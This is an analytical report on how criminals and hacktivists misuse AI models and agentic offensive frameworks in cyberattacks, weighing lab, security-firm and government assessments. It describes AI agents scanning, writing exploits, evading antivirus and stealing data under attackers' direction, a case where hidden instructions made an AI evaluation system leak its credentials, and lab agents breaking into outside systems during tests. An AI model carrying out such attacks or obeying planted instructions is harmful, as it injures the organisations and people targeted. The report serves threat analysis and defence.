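# How criminals and other non-state groups use AI in cyberattacks: documented cases, threat assessments and the limits of the evidence

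## The actors, the stages of an attack and the sources of the reports

Criminals, political activists and others without government backing now use AI in cyberattacks. They mostly use language models, programs such as Claude or Gemini that produce text and computer code on request, to write fraudulent messages, look for weaknesses in other people's computers, break in, and sort what they steal. Nearly everything the public knows about this comes from security firms, government cybersecurity agencies and the AI labs whose models attackers misuse.

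These organisations interpret the same trend differently. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, argues that AI has given individuals and small crews a reach that only well-funded state services used to have. The summary of *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more restrained. It says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. A sceptic could answer both that the published cases are too few, and too selectively chosen by the organisations that publish them, to settle the matter.

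### The main kinds of non-state actor

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government. The term covers criminals, hacktivists (activists who hack for a political cause) and lone hackers. It also covers private firms and freelancers, unless someone has shown that a government gave them the job. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) sorts attackers by motive: money for criminals, ideology for hacktivists, satisfaction for thrill-seekers, and discontent for insiders who act against their employer.

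Extortion crews steal a company's data, or lock it with ransomware (software that scrambles files until the victim pays), and demand money. In data extortion, the crew threatens to publish or sell the stolen data without locking the victim's files. Anthropic attributes one such case to suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective, who copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to force a payment.

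Fraud rings target people more than networks, mainly through phishing, which uses messages to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. They can rent many of the tools they need. One rental service, Darcula, has helped its customers impersonate more than 200 organisations, according to *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, the yearly survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025). Access brokers specialise in obtaining access to a company's systems and selling it to others, who then do the stealing.

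Hacktivists are the most visible actors. Boutemeur and colleagues analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and attributed almost 80% of them to hacktivism. Most of these were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it stop responding, and they usually had very little effect. Break-ins made up 17.8% of the incidents, and criminals were the largest group behind them. By contrast, the French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic caught in the spring of 2026 worked alone against European political parties, media and think-tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

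That hacktivist was also a lone hacker, and the kinds of actor overlap in other ways. A Russian-speaking actor in Anthropic's cases combined extortion with preparation for fraud. The actor took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, and also mass-produced verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and kept them for later use.

In 2022 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security roughly matched kinds of actor to levels of skill. States were the most skilled, organised criminals varied widely, and hacktivists mostly relied on widely available tools that took little skill to use. A large part of the dispute is whether this pattern still holds now that attackers can use AI.

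This report covers state operations only for comparison, because judging whether a small group has reached the level of a state requires some knowledge of what states do. State and non-state groups are not always easy to tell apart. A "state-aligned" group is one whose work serves a government's interests, whether or not the government directs or pays it, and some such groups closely resemble freelancers. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. Their automated collection matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic named no agency that had hired them.

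During tests in 2026, AI labs' own agents broke into outside systems. These incidents also fall outside the subject because no outside attacker used the models. They are evidence of how capable and controllable the models are, but not of what criminals or hacktivists do with AI.

### The stages of an intrusion

In an invented case, two people decide to extort a chain of furniture shops that has 200 staff, an online store and one overworked IT manager.

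They begin with reconnaissance, listing the company's internet-facing systems, collecting staff names and finding a shop assistant's password in an old leak. The password still works on the remote login page, which gives them first access. If it had failed, they could have tried phishing, or a known flaw in software that the IT manager had not updated. They would hardly need a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker when attackers first use it. The assistant's account gives them access to very little, so the pair move through the network, collecting more passwords until one opens the customer database. They copy the database to a server they control, then make money from it by demanding a ransom, selling the records, or both.

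Real attacks stop early or skip stages. An access broker would sell the login and leave. A fraud ring might send false invoices to the company's customers without ever touching its network. The entry point also affects how often an attempt succeeds. In data from Boutemeur and colleagues, phishing was the entry point in about 60% of cases and software flaws in 21.3%, but only 27% of the phishing cases led to a confirmed intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of the cases that began with a flaw. The outcome of most of the other phishing cases is unknown.

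Dividing an attack into five stages is also a simplification. Anthropic used eight to describe the activity of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The extra stages included testing stolen passwords before using or reselling them, and creating new credentials inside the victim's systems so that the attackers would keep their access after a password change.

Investigators make finer distinctions with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve. Its shared labels let a lab, a security firm and a government agency compare cases they have described separately.

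### Chatbot, coding agent and framework

A chatbot answers questions. The person asking has to carry each answer to the keyboard, try it, and come back with the result.

An agent is a language model connected to tools in a loop, so that it can act, read the result and choose the next step. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, works with programs and files. It can write a script, run it, find the error and fix it. Programmers use such agents all day for ordinary work, which is one reason misuse is hard to detect.

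An agentic offensive framework is software that gives a model hacking tools, a planner and a memory. Developers often build these frameworks for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes how one of them, ARTEX, works. An operator enters a target and an objective. A planning agent splits the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework keeps assets, findings and progress in one shared record. The operator has relatively little to do once the task begins.

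Much of a framework's advantage over a chatbot comes from its shared record. An attacker using a chatbot has to remember which attempts to get in failed and which password worked on which system. A framework stores all of this, so each new task can use everything earlier tasks found, and several tasks can run at once.

For the furniture chain, the contributions might look like this:

| Stage | Chatbot | Coding agent | Framework |
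|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Explains what the public information means | Writes and runs a program to collect and sort it | Maps exposed systems and lists possible ways in |
| First access | Drafts a believable email to a member of staff | Builds the fake page behind the email | Tries many known weaknesses and records the results |
| Movement inside | Explains an unfamiliar system | Runs commands through the stolen account | Works on several machines at once |
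| Theft of data | Suggests which files are likely to matter | Writes software to copy and sort them | Passes each find on to the next task |
| Making money | Drafts the ransom demand | Ranks the stolen records by resale value | Adds little: people mostly set the price and negotiate |

The right-hand column is the one that is changing. In November 2026, Cisco Talos still listed AI moving through a network unaided, followed by theft, as the likely next development, although it had also seen frameworks automate an entire attack chain. By then, Anthropic had reported theft by teams of AI agents.

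The boundary between the last two columns is also unclear. Some groups in Anthropic's cases wrote their own frameworks around a general-purpose model, while others downloaded a public framework, PentAGI. Code built around a model is called scaffolding. In its study of 832 accounts, Anthropic expected scaffolding to become a better sign of a dangerous user than the techniques the user asks about.

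Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) documents malware that gets some of its instructions by querying a language model while running on a victim's machine. This use fits none of the columns. Google linked one such program, which was in use against Ukraine, to a Russian state group. Another, PROMPTFLUX, had lures typical of financially motivated attackers, but it was unfinished and could not yet compromise a device.

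### What each kind of reporter can see

If the two extortionists used a commercial coding agent, no single source would have a full record of the attack. The lab that runs the model could read their requests, such as to sort a table or explain an error, but it might not know whose table it was and would not learn whether the furniture chain paid. The chain's security firm would find a login at an odd hour and a burst of commands, but not the prompts. The national cybersecurity agency would receive a report from the victim, perhaps weeks later, and might have intelligence about the pair from another source.

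The lab often has the earliest view of an attack, because attackers plan and build with its model before they strike, but it also loses sight of the attack early. Anthropic wrote that it can no longer see influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) once they go live, and it relied on open sources, industry data and public reporting for what happened afterwards. The same limit should apply to ransom negotiations over email. A lab also can't see what attackers do with anyone else's model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid monitoring, so a lab's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

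That gap could be large. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't see how it is used. The NCSC judged it almost certain that most groups below the top state actors would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Even on its own service, a lab may misidentify an attacker who uses a stolen API key, the secret string that lets a program use a paid service on its owner's account.

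The cases that AI labs publish are also a selection. Anthropic states that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they do not represent typical misuse. Such cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but a poor guide to how often it happens.

Security firms examine damaged networks and malware, and they scan the internet for attackers' equipment. They find real activity against real victims, but they usually have to infer AI's role from the speed of the commands or from software left behind. Scans can also mislead. Cisco Talos found more than 700 PentAGI installations reachable on the internet, but the count alone doesn't show how many belonged to criminals and how many to the legitimate testers such tools are made for.

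Google is unusual in both running a major AI model and investigating break-ins, which it does through its security firm Mandiant. For its 2025 report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on misuse of Gemini, malware samples, and advertisements in English- and Russian-language criminal forums. Sellers on these forums claimed that almost every notable AI tool they offered could support phishing. Such claims are better evidence of demand than of whether the tools work.

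Governments hear from victims and can add intelligence that nobody else has. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, is an example: the agency's assessments combine classified material with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The cost is that outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency disclosed "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson then declined to tell Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, how many federal agencies were among them. (The alert refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents". US agencies have used that term for AI in official notices since a 2026 executive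 order, and it does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

An agency's figures also depend on which organisations it covers. Espionage made up 7.2% of activity in the EU-wide data of Boutemeur and colleagues. In CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers threats to the EU's own institutions, espionage and prepositioning (gaining access now for use later) made up 38%, and cybercrime 30%. The periods differ somewhat, but the difference in targets probably explains more of the gap. Differences in when attacks become public distort the figures further. Ransomware crews and hacktivists often announce their attacks themselves, whereas espionage typically becomes public after a delay of between six months and more than four years. Boutemeur and colleagues add that increased reporting of a threat can reflect the audience's interest rather than more frequent attacks, which is relevant to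 AI because the subject is fashionable.

Sometimes two organisations report on the same activity from different sides. In July 2026, Microsoft published an analysis of a method for infecting hotel guests' devices. Anthropic later described the same method from the side of the attackers, a Russian espionage group that had used Claude in the operation. Such matches are the closest the field has to independent confirmation, and they depend on organisations choosing to share what they know.

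### Six reports, 2024 to 2026

- **February 2024:** OpenAI, working with Microsoft, announced that it had closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated hacking groups.
- **5 November 2025:** The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported malware that queries language models while it runs.
- **November 2025:** Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used its model to carry out attacks autonomously.
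- **September 2026:** Anthropic reported that criminals and a hacktivist had adopted the same way of working.
- **24 November 2026:** The NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as reported by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.
- **1 December 2026:** CISA circulated its alert on agentic offensive frameworks, dated the day before.

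## The view that AI gives small groups the capability of states

Anthropic argues that the skill shown in a cyberattack is no longer a clue to who carried it out, because AI lets a lone hacker or a small group run operations that used to take a government's staff and money. Investigators had long seen a well-built operation as a sign of a government and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Google's threat analysts make an argument related to Anthropic's in more cautious terms.

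### The argument from labour and tooling

The first premise is that state hackers stood apart mostly because they had more skilled people and better tools. A government service could pay one team to study targets, another to write custom malware, and others to carry out the intrusion and read the stolen files. Few criminals could afford that. Secret techniques mattered less. Anthropic describes the attacks in its 2026 cases, including those by a Russian espionage group, as familiar ones that relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing.

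The second premise is that language models now supply both the labour and the tools. Anthropic lists reconnaissance, exploitation, tool development and data processing as work that attackers have handed to models, which can do many tasks in parallel and faster than people can. One person can run several break-ins at once and have a model write a new tool whenever an old one fails. For this reason, Anthropic worries less about AI mass-producing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) than about AI speeding up every stage of an attack.

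Anthropic concludes that the main difference between states and other attackers is "no longer sophistication but intent". At a minimum, this means that an investigator cannot infer from an attack's sophistication that a government was behind it. That claim requires only some overlap in ability, so it could be true even if the best state hackers were still far ahead. Anthropic also means that non-state actors now have access to capabilities that only states used to have, which is a stronger claim.

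Anthropic made an earlier version of the argument in August 2025, thirteen months before it compared small groups with states. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) said that one operator with AI could have the impact of a whole cybercriminal team, and that an attack's complexity no longer revealed the attacker's skill.

Google's language also became stronger, over a shorter period. In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May it reported a move towards "industrial-scale" use. In September it described a criminal who had taken over an organisation's cloud servers. The criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to steal thousands of passwords and keys from other organisations. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours,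 according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

Google's claim is narrower than Anthropic's. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* summarises it as saying that AI lets attackers operate at a scale more typical of larger and better-resourced groups, such as those affiliated with states. The claim covers how much attackers can do, but not whether they can do the hardest things that states do.

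Anthropic's argument rests mainly on four cases of non-state activity. It labels each actor with a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group.

### GTG-2002: one extortionist, at least 17 organisations

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions listing preferred methods, but Anthropic found that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

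The agent worked at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords inside the networks, and rewrote hacking tools when the first attempts to hide them from antivirus software failed. It sorted the stolen files, which included medical records, bank details and defence documents under US export controls. It analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's own figures and the regulations for its industry.

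The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic writes elsewhere in its report that they were occasionally higher. It does not say whether anyone paid. The number of victims is also uncertain, because Anthropic says the campaign "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations. The ransom note in the report is a simulation made to illustrate the case. In it, the extortionist claims to have compromised the victim's entire infrastructure, the kind of claim criminals make to get victims to pay.

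### GTG-50014: crews linked to ShinyHunters

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates carried out the largest thefts in the 2026 report. They used separate tools and routines, but Anthropic treated them as parts of one operation because their methods and aims were similar.

One French-speaking affiliate automated the search for ways to break into systems. This person used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million different Android apps, take them apart and search the code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside by mistake. The passwords and keys that worked went straight to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. These and a separate supply of stolen logins for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, led to most of the affiliate's confirmed breaches.

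The 1.8 million figure is weak evidence for the argument. The affiliate searched the apps with an existing secret-scanning program, and Anthropic does not say how much of the pipeline Claude wrote or ran. A competent programmer could have built something similar before language models existed, though probably more slowly.

Other breaches depend more clearly on AI. One affiliate broke into a provider of online business software and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. That is roughly one set a minute, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a breach of another software vendor, the attacker used Claude to understand the vendor's systems and build bulk-export tools, and took data from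 thousands of customer organisations.

The crews were fast. In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, an attacker used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The more than one terabyte of data stolen from the technology provider included hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment-card records. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

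Two of the details Anthropic reports come only from the attackers, and it presents them as claims. The attackers said they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. One attacker also said it had collected bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the firms it had robbed.

Anthropic's description of how these people worked is directly relevant to the second premise. An operator often gave the AI a general goal, such as finding a use for a stolen password, and let it examine the system, write and run programs, and repeat until the task was done. Very often the operator may not have understood the victim's system at all, in which case the model was supplying knowledge as well as labour.

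### GTG-50029: a hacktivist and a search site for people's politics

Anthropic's best example of a small actor with a long reach is the French-speaking hacktivist of spring 2026. Anthropic did not name the targets, but Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identified them as French far-right organisations.

The actor ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's API keys, found with a purpose-built scanner. A framework managed several sub-agents, which studied targets before and after a break-in, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The actor got into websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running them. In a single session, Claude helped develop and debug the exploit and a system for testing it. The exploit worked on at least four victims'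 sites.

The actor got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. It took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including some that listed people's political opinions. It also stole party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. At one media outlet, the actor planted a script that profiled thousands of readers' browsers, and used it to hunt for the logins of editorial staff. At another target, the actor tampered with the backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

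The actor then built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including national health identifiers and data from justice-system breaches. The actor published it on the dark web (sites reachable only with special software), where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

Anthropic wrote that one person created the entire platform. The French journalist Emmanuel Paquette wrote of one hacker "or one team" in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d'extrême droite* (2026), which appears to describe the same campaign. Paquette also reported that the attacker had used at least one Chinese AI model as well as Claude. If five people did the work, AI replaced less labour than Anthropic suggests. The use of a second model also means that Anthropic's logs probably cover only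 part of what AI did.

### GTG-50020: from hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking actor who combined extortion with preparation for fraud, attacked hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms for money before turning to the AI industry in 2026. The actor first succeeded against an AI vendor that used an automated system to evaluate models. Hidden instructions given to that system made it reveal its credentials, including working API keys for several AI providers. The actor then used the victim's account to continue the attacks.

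Next, the actor tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with slight changes for each target. For part of this work, the actor used an open-source security-testing platform, where AI agents tested web applications for weaknesses without supervision and exploited what they found. Anthropic does not say how many of the companies the actor got into.

The actor tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. This is both the clearest case in the report of a non-state actor pursuing one specific, well-defended target and the clearest failure. A single failure proves little, since state hackers fail too and Anthropic was reporting on an attempt to reach its own model. Still, the actor failed to get what it most wanted, even though it could attack thirty companies in four days.

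### Did labour and tools separate states from criminals?

Anthropic's own account implies that labour was only part of the gap between small groups and states. In describing the Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha, it says cyber operations used to be limited by the supply of working exploits and of skilled people to use them. An exploit is more like a secret technique than like labour, because it is worth most while nobody else knows about the flaw. If exploits were a large part of the gap, AI that only supplied labour would not close it; models would also have to find new flaws.

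Some evidence suggests that they can. The hacktivist's WordPress flaw is one example. In May 2026, Google also identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with AI's help, the first such case it had found (Larsen 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*). The Changsha group produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic called "possible" zero-days in a month, though the group may not count as non-state.

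These findings seem slightly inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. The most likely explanation is that a familiar kind of attack exploited a new flaw. Hackers have broken into badly protected websites for decades, and doing so through an undocumented flaw is still the same kind of attack, though it takes more than reusing a published exploit.

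The first premise also leaves out advantages of states that have little to do with labour or tools and that a language model does not supply. States can work patiently over long periods. For example, Google reported in June 2026 that a group linked to China had spied for years on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America, according to SecurityWeek. States can also protect their hackers from arrest, and combine what they steal with informants' reports and intercepted calls.

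Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the attackers' lack of patience may reflect what they want more than what they can do. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, and a hacktivist wants the public to know, so neither has much reason to stay hidden for years. This fits Anthropic's point about intent. It also means the four cases cannot show whether a small group could run a long, quiet espionage operation if it wanted to.

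At least one affiliate was careless in ways that can't be explained as deliberate. Even with AI, the French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate lacked a professional's discipline and exposed the address of a server used in the attacks, along with passwords for the tools.

### Do models now supply the labour and the tools?

The cases best support the claim that AI can supply the labour a small group lacks. One operation involved studying 42 political organisations, cleaning tens of millions of rows of leaked data and writing a search engine for the data. If one person did all this in a few months while also carrying out a series of break-ins, they probably needed a great deal of help. The 34-hour theft of login tokens supports the same conclusion, because Anthropic could see AI agents doing the work.

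It is harder to establish "uplift", meaning how much more these actors achieved with AI than they would have without it. Anthropic writes that even a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators and specialist knowledge. This is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement, and the timing is approximate, since by August 2025 Anthropic had already described one criminal using Claude to help run a campaign against 17 organisations. Some of the actors were also experienced. ShinyHunters was known for several large thefts, and GTG-50020 had stolen from hotel platforms before targeting AI companies. AI may have helped these groups expand operations that were already successful.

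Free software has also narrowed the gap in tools. GTG-50020 and the hacktivist used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. Some of what looks like help from Claude is therefore the work of the frameworks' programmers, and a small group could use the same software with a different model.

Anthropic's most important caveat is that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. The argument still holds if AI replaces labour, which a model does even when it follows detailed instructions. It does not depend on how far the software ran by itself, which varied widely across Anthropic's cases. However, the caveat weakens the slogan that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because the judgement of the person directing those operations probably still mattered.

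The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used less than the best AI available, which supports the company's view. All of the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which it attributes to safeguards that limit harmful cyber work. Attackers who found a model as powerful as Fable or Mythos without such safeguards could presumably do more.

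States use AI too, so small groups may not have caught up with them even if models supply both labour and tools. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Whether AI narrows the gap depends on how it helps. Suppose a crew has 2 people and a state unit has 200. If AI gives each group the equivalent of 100 extra workers, the totals become 102 and 300, and the state's advantage shrinks from 100:1 to about 3:1. If AI instead makes every person ten times as productive, the totals become 20 and 2,000, and the advantage stays at 100:1.

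In the documented cases, AI replaced some human work but still relied on people for the rest. Agents that work unattended are like extra workers, available to anyone who can pay for them or steal the means to pay. But Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Where these tasks require people, larger groups can do more of them. Anthropic's statement that AI has "leveled the playing field" depends on the extra workers mattering more than the advantage of having more people. That may be right, but Anthropic's report does not compare the output of states and small groups in a way that would test it.

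### State-level capability or state-level volume?

"State-level" can refer to how many targets an attacker can handle or how difficult a target it can breach. The cases are good evidence that attackers can handle many targets. One supplier breach gave attackers data from about 200 organisations, and another gave them data from thousands. One actor, or one small team, kept track of 42 political targets.

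There is much less evidence that small groups can break into well-defended targets. The 2025 extortionist chose victims by scanning for weak systems, and many of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions began with passwords or keys that someone had already exposed. An attacker who goes after whatever is easy to enter can collect many victims without defeating a good defence. The hacktivist chose targets in advance, which is harder, and as far as Anthropic could tell, failed to get into most of them. The successes included a campaign platform with an exposed search function and several WordPress sites. The closest thing to control over physical equipment is the unproved boast about car chargers.

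John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google Threat Intelligence Group, described the attacks in much the same way in November 2026. He said they exploit unfixed problems with much greater speed and scale, rather than relying on "groundbreaking methods". Mancini's article *Google* (The Hill, 2026) quoted the remark alongside the company's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Google evidently thinks that attacks can be newly autonomous and still get in through familiar weaknesses.

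Being able to do more work can give a group a new capability, though, and the hacktivist's search engine is the best example. Compiling a searchable file on the politics of thousands of citizens used to take a security service, with clerks to gather the records and match the names. The steps aren't technically very hard, but they required a lot of labour, which the hacktivist no longer needed. The claim that AI gives small groups the capability of states is not exaggerated for jobs like this one, where the obstacle was the amount of tedious work.

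## The view that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper

Government cybersecurity agencies agree that AI now does much of the tedious work of an attack, but they say attackers still get in through weaknesses that defenders have known about for years, using tools that were already easy to get. AI has reduced the time, patience and money an attack requires. If the agencies are right, the precautions that used to stop most attacks should still do so.

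### Old weaknesses and common tools

The main official statement of this argument is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an NCSC blog post of 24 November 2026. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote it with an incident handler and a data scientist. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks involving agentic frameworks, yet "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted by Martin). The tools that the AI agents ran gave typical attackers nothing they could not already get.

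Most of the weaknesses are mistakes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC listed passwords and keys left in stored code, unchanged default passwords, systems with no login check, errors in cloud configuration files, and badly protected APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network that people or AI agents could use later.

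The NCSC thinks the real change is that attackers can work faster and more persistently for little money. An AI agent with a framework can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes. It tries every password and entry point it finds, and uses error messages to correct its next attempt. These attacks are cheap because attackers can run open-weight models themselves or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

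CISA reached the same conclusion a week later. It wrote that frameworks increase the number of organisations attackers attack and the variety of routes they try, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples. The NCSC's list also includes ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, but its other entries are RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon.

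CISA mostly recommends what security specialists were already recommending. It says organisations should take systems off the internet where they can, install updates promptly, and give each account only the access it needs. It also recommends dividing networks, so that one break-in does not give access to everything, and requiring a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture. The NCSC wrote that established good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

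*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. This agreement would be stronger evidence if each agency had investigated separately. CISA, for instance, wrote its alert with help from Canada's cybersecurity agency and referred readers to the NCSC's post and an earlier FBI alert. Still, CISA had itself responded to incidents involving the frameworks, so it was not just repeating what others had found.

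### How ARTEX follows up a lead

ARTEX illustrates how old tools can produce much faster attacks. Security testers have long used scanners, programs that check systems for known weaknesses and list possible problems. Someone then has to investigate the list, and many entries turn out to be of no use. An attacker with many targets would normally pursue only the most promising ones.

In *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a blog post from the security firm TrustedSec, Justin Elze explains that a framework assigns this follow-up work to its agents. An agent that finds a password, for example, can check whether the password still works and what it opens.

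Suppose attackers direct a framework at the invented furniture chain. A scan finds an old ordering page for suppliers that the company has forgotten. The agent's first attempt to get in fails, but it learns something about the page's software from the error message and changes its approach. The second attempt exposes a file containing a password, which the agent tries on the company's other systems until one accepts it. Meanwhile, other agents are doing the same to forty other shops. A competent hacker could have done any of this by hand, but probably wouldn't have spent a week on a furniture chain's supplier page.

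The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that ARTEX does especially well against forgotten systems like this one. The bureau mentions supplier portals, staff applications and old services, which get less security attention than a company's main products. The weaknesses it saw exploited include weak administrator passwords, leaked login details and missing login checks, much like those on the NCSC's list. It also saw more technical attacks, such as forged login credentials, but these are established techniques too.

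ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. DeepSeek's Flash family was the most common choice on the attackers' installations that analysts examined. These models were capable and fairly cheap, and they had no visible safeguards against this use. This supports the argument about price, since these attackers were not relying on the most powerful models available.

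Elze also describes the limits of such frameworks. They need suitable tools and a target they can reach, and they can use a great deal of paid model time investigating a false alarm. It is hard to judge an attack's capability from the framework's name alone, because capability also depends on the model and the attacker's existing access.

### From release to the FBI's warnings

According to the FBI, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August. The FBI says malicious use began no later than August, so attackers adopted the framework within weeks of either release date. Within ten weeks of the release, between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is similar to bookmarking it.

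The developer made the code unavailable on 8 October, after reports of abuse. The developer said ARTEX was meant for authorised tests within agreed limits and, Greig reports, denied any responsibility for crimes committed with it. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that other people had already copied and adapted the code, that a commercial version called ARTEX PRO was available, and that thousands of ARTEX control consoles first appeared online after the removal.

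Companies published the first detailed guidance. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) set out how organisations could respond to highly automated break-ins that use such frameworks. The FBI issued its alert on 13 November, covering ten industries, including finance, energy, healthcare and law. The alert highlighted attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which financially motivated thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people.

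The alert's other main example shows how easily the scale of these attacks can be overstated. The FBI first wrote that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, an IT supplier, had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert from 19 November, instead has "attempted sign-ins". The Hacker News' summary of Microsoft's findings supports the later wording. Microsoft found that the agents had tried to sign in to the 2,250 systems and had got into some customers' environments, but the summary does not specify how many.

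In early December the FBI widened its focus from a single tool to the whole class of such tools. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 1 December the FBI's director, Kash Patel, publicised Countershift, a six-step approach to strengthening defences. On 5 December the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which treats ARTEX as one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". It adds law enforcement to the list of sectors under attack, but names no victims and gives no number of incidents.

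### The European Commission incident

The European Commission is the most prominent victim linked to ARTEX, although it has not named the tool. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 19 November that the Commission had detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October. He called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign", according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) says this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool.

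The link to ARTEX comes from an EU official, who told Politico that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, had identified the framework, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The source is plausible but second-hand.

The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline to protect them, so some of the disruption may have come from its own response. While the investigation was still open, Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and did not know of any ransom demand. The Commission did notify "affected individuals", which suggests the attack affected at least some people.

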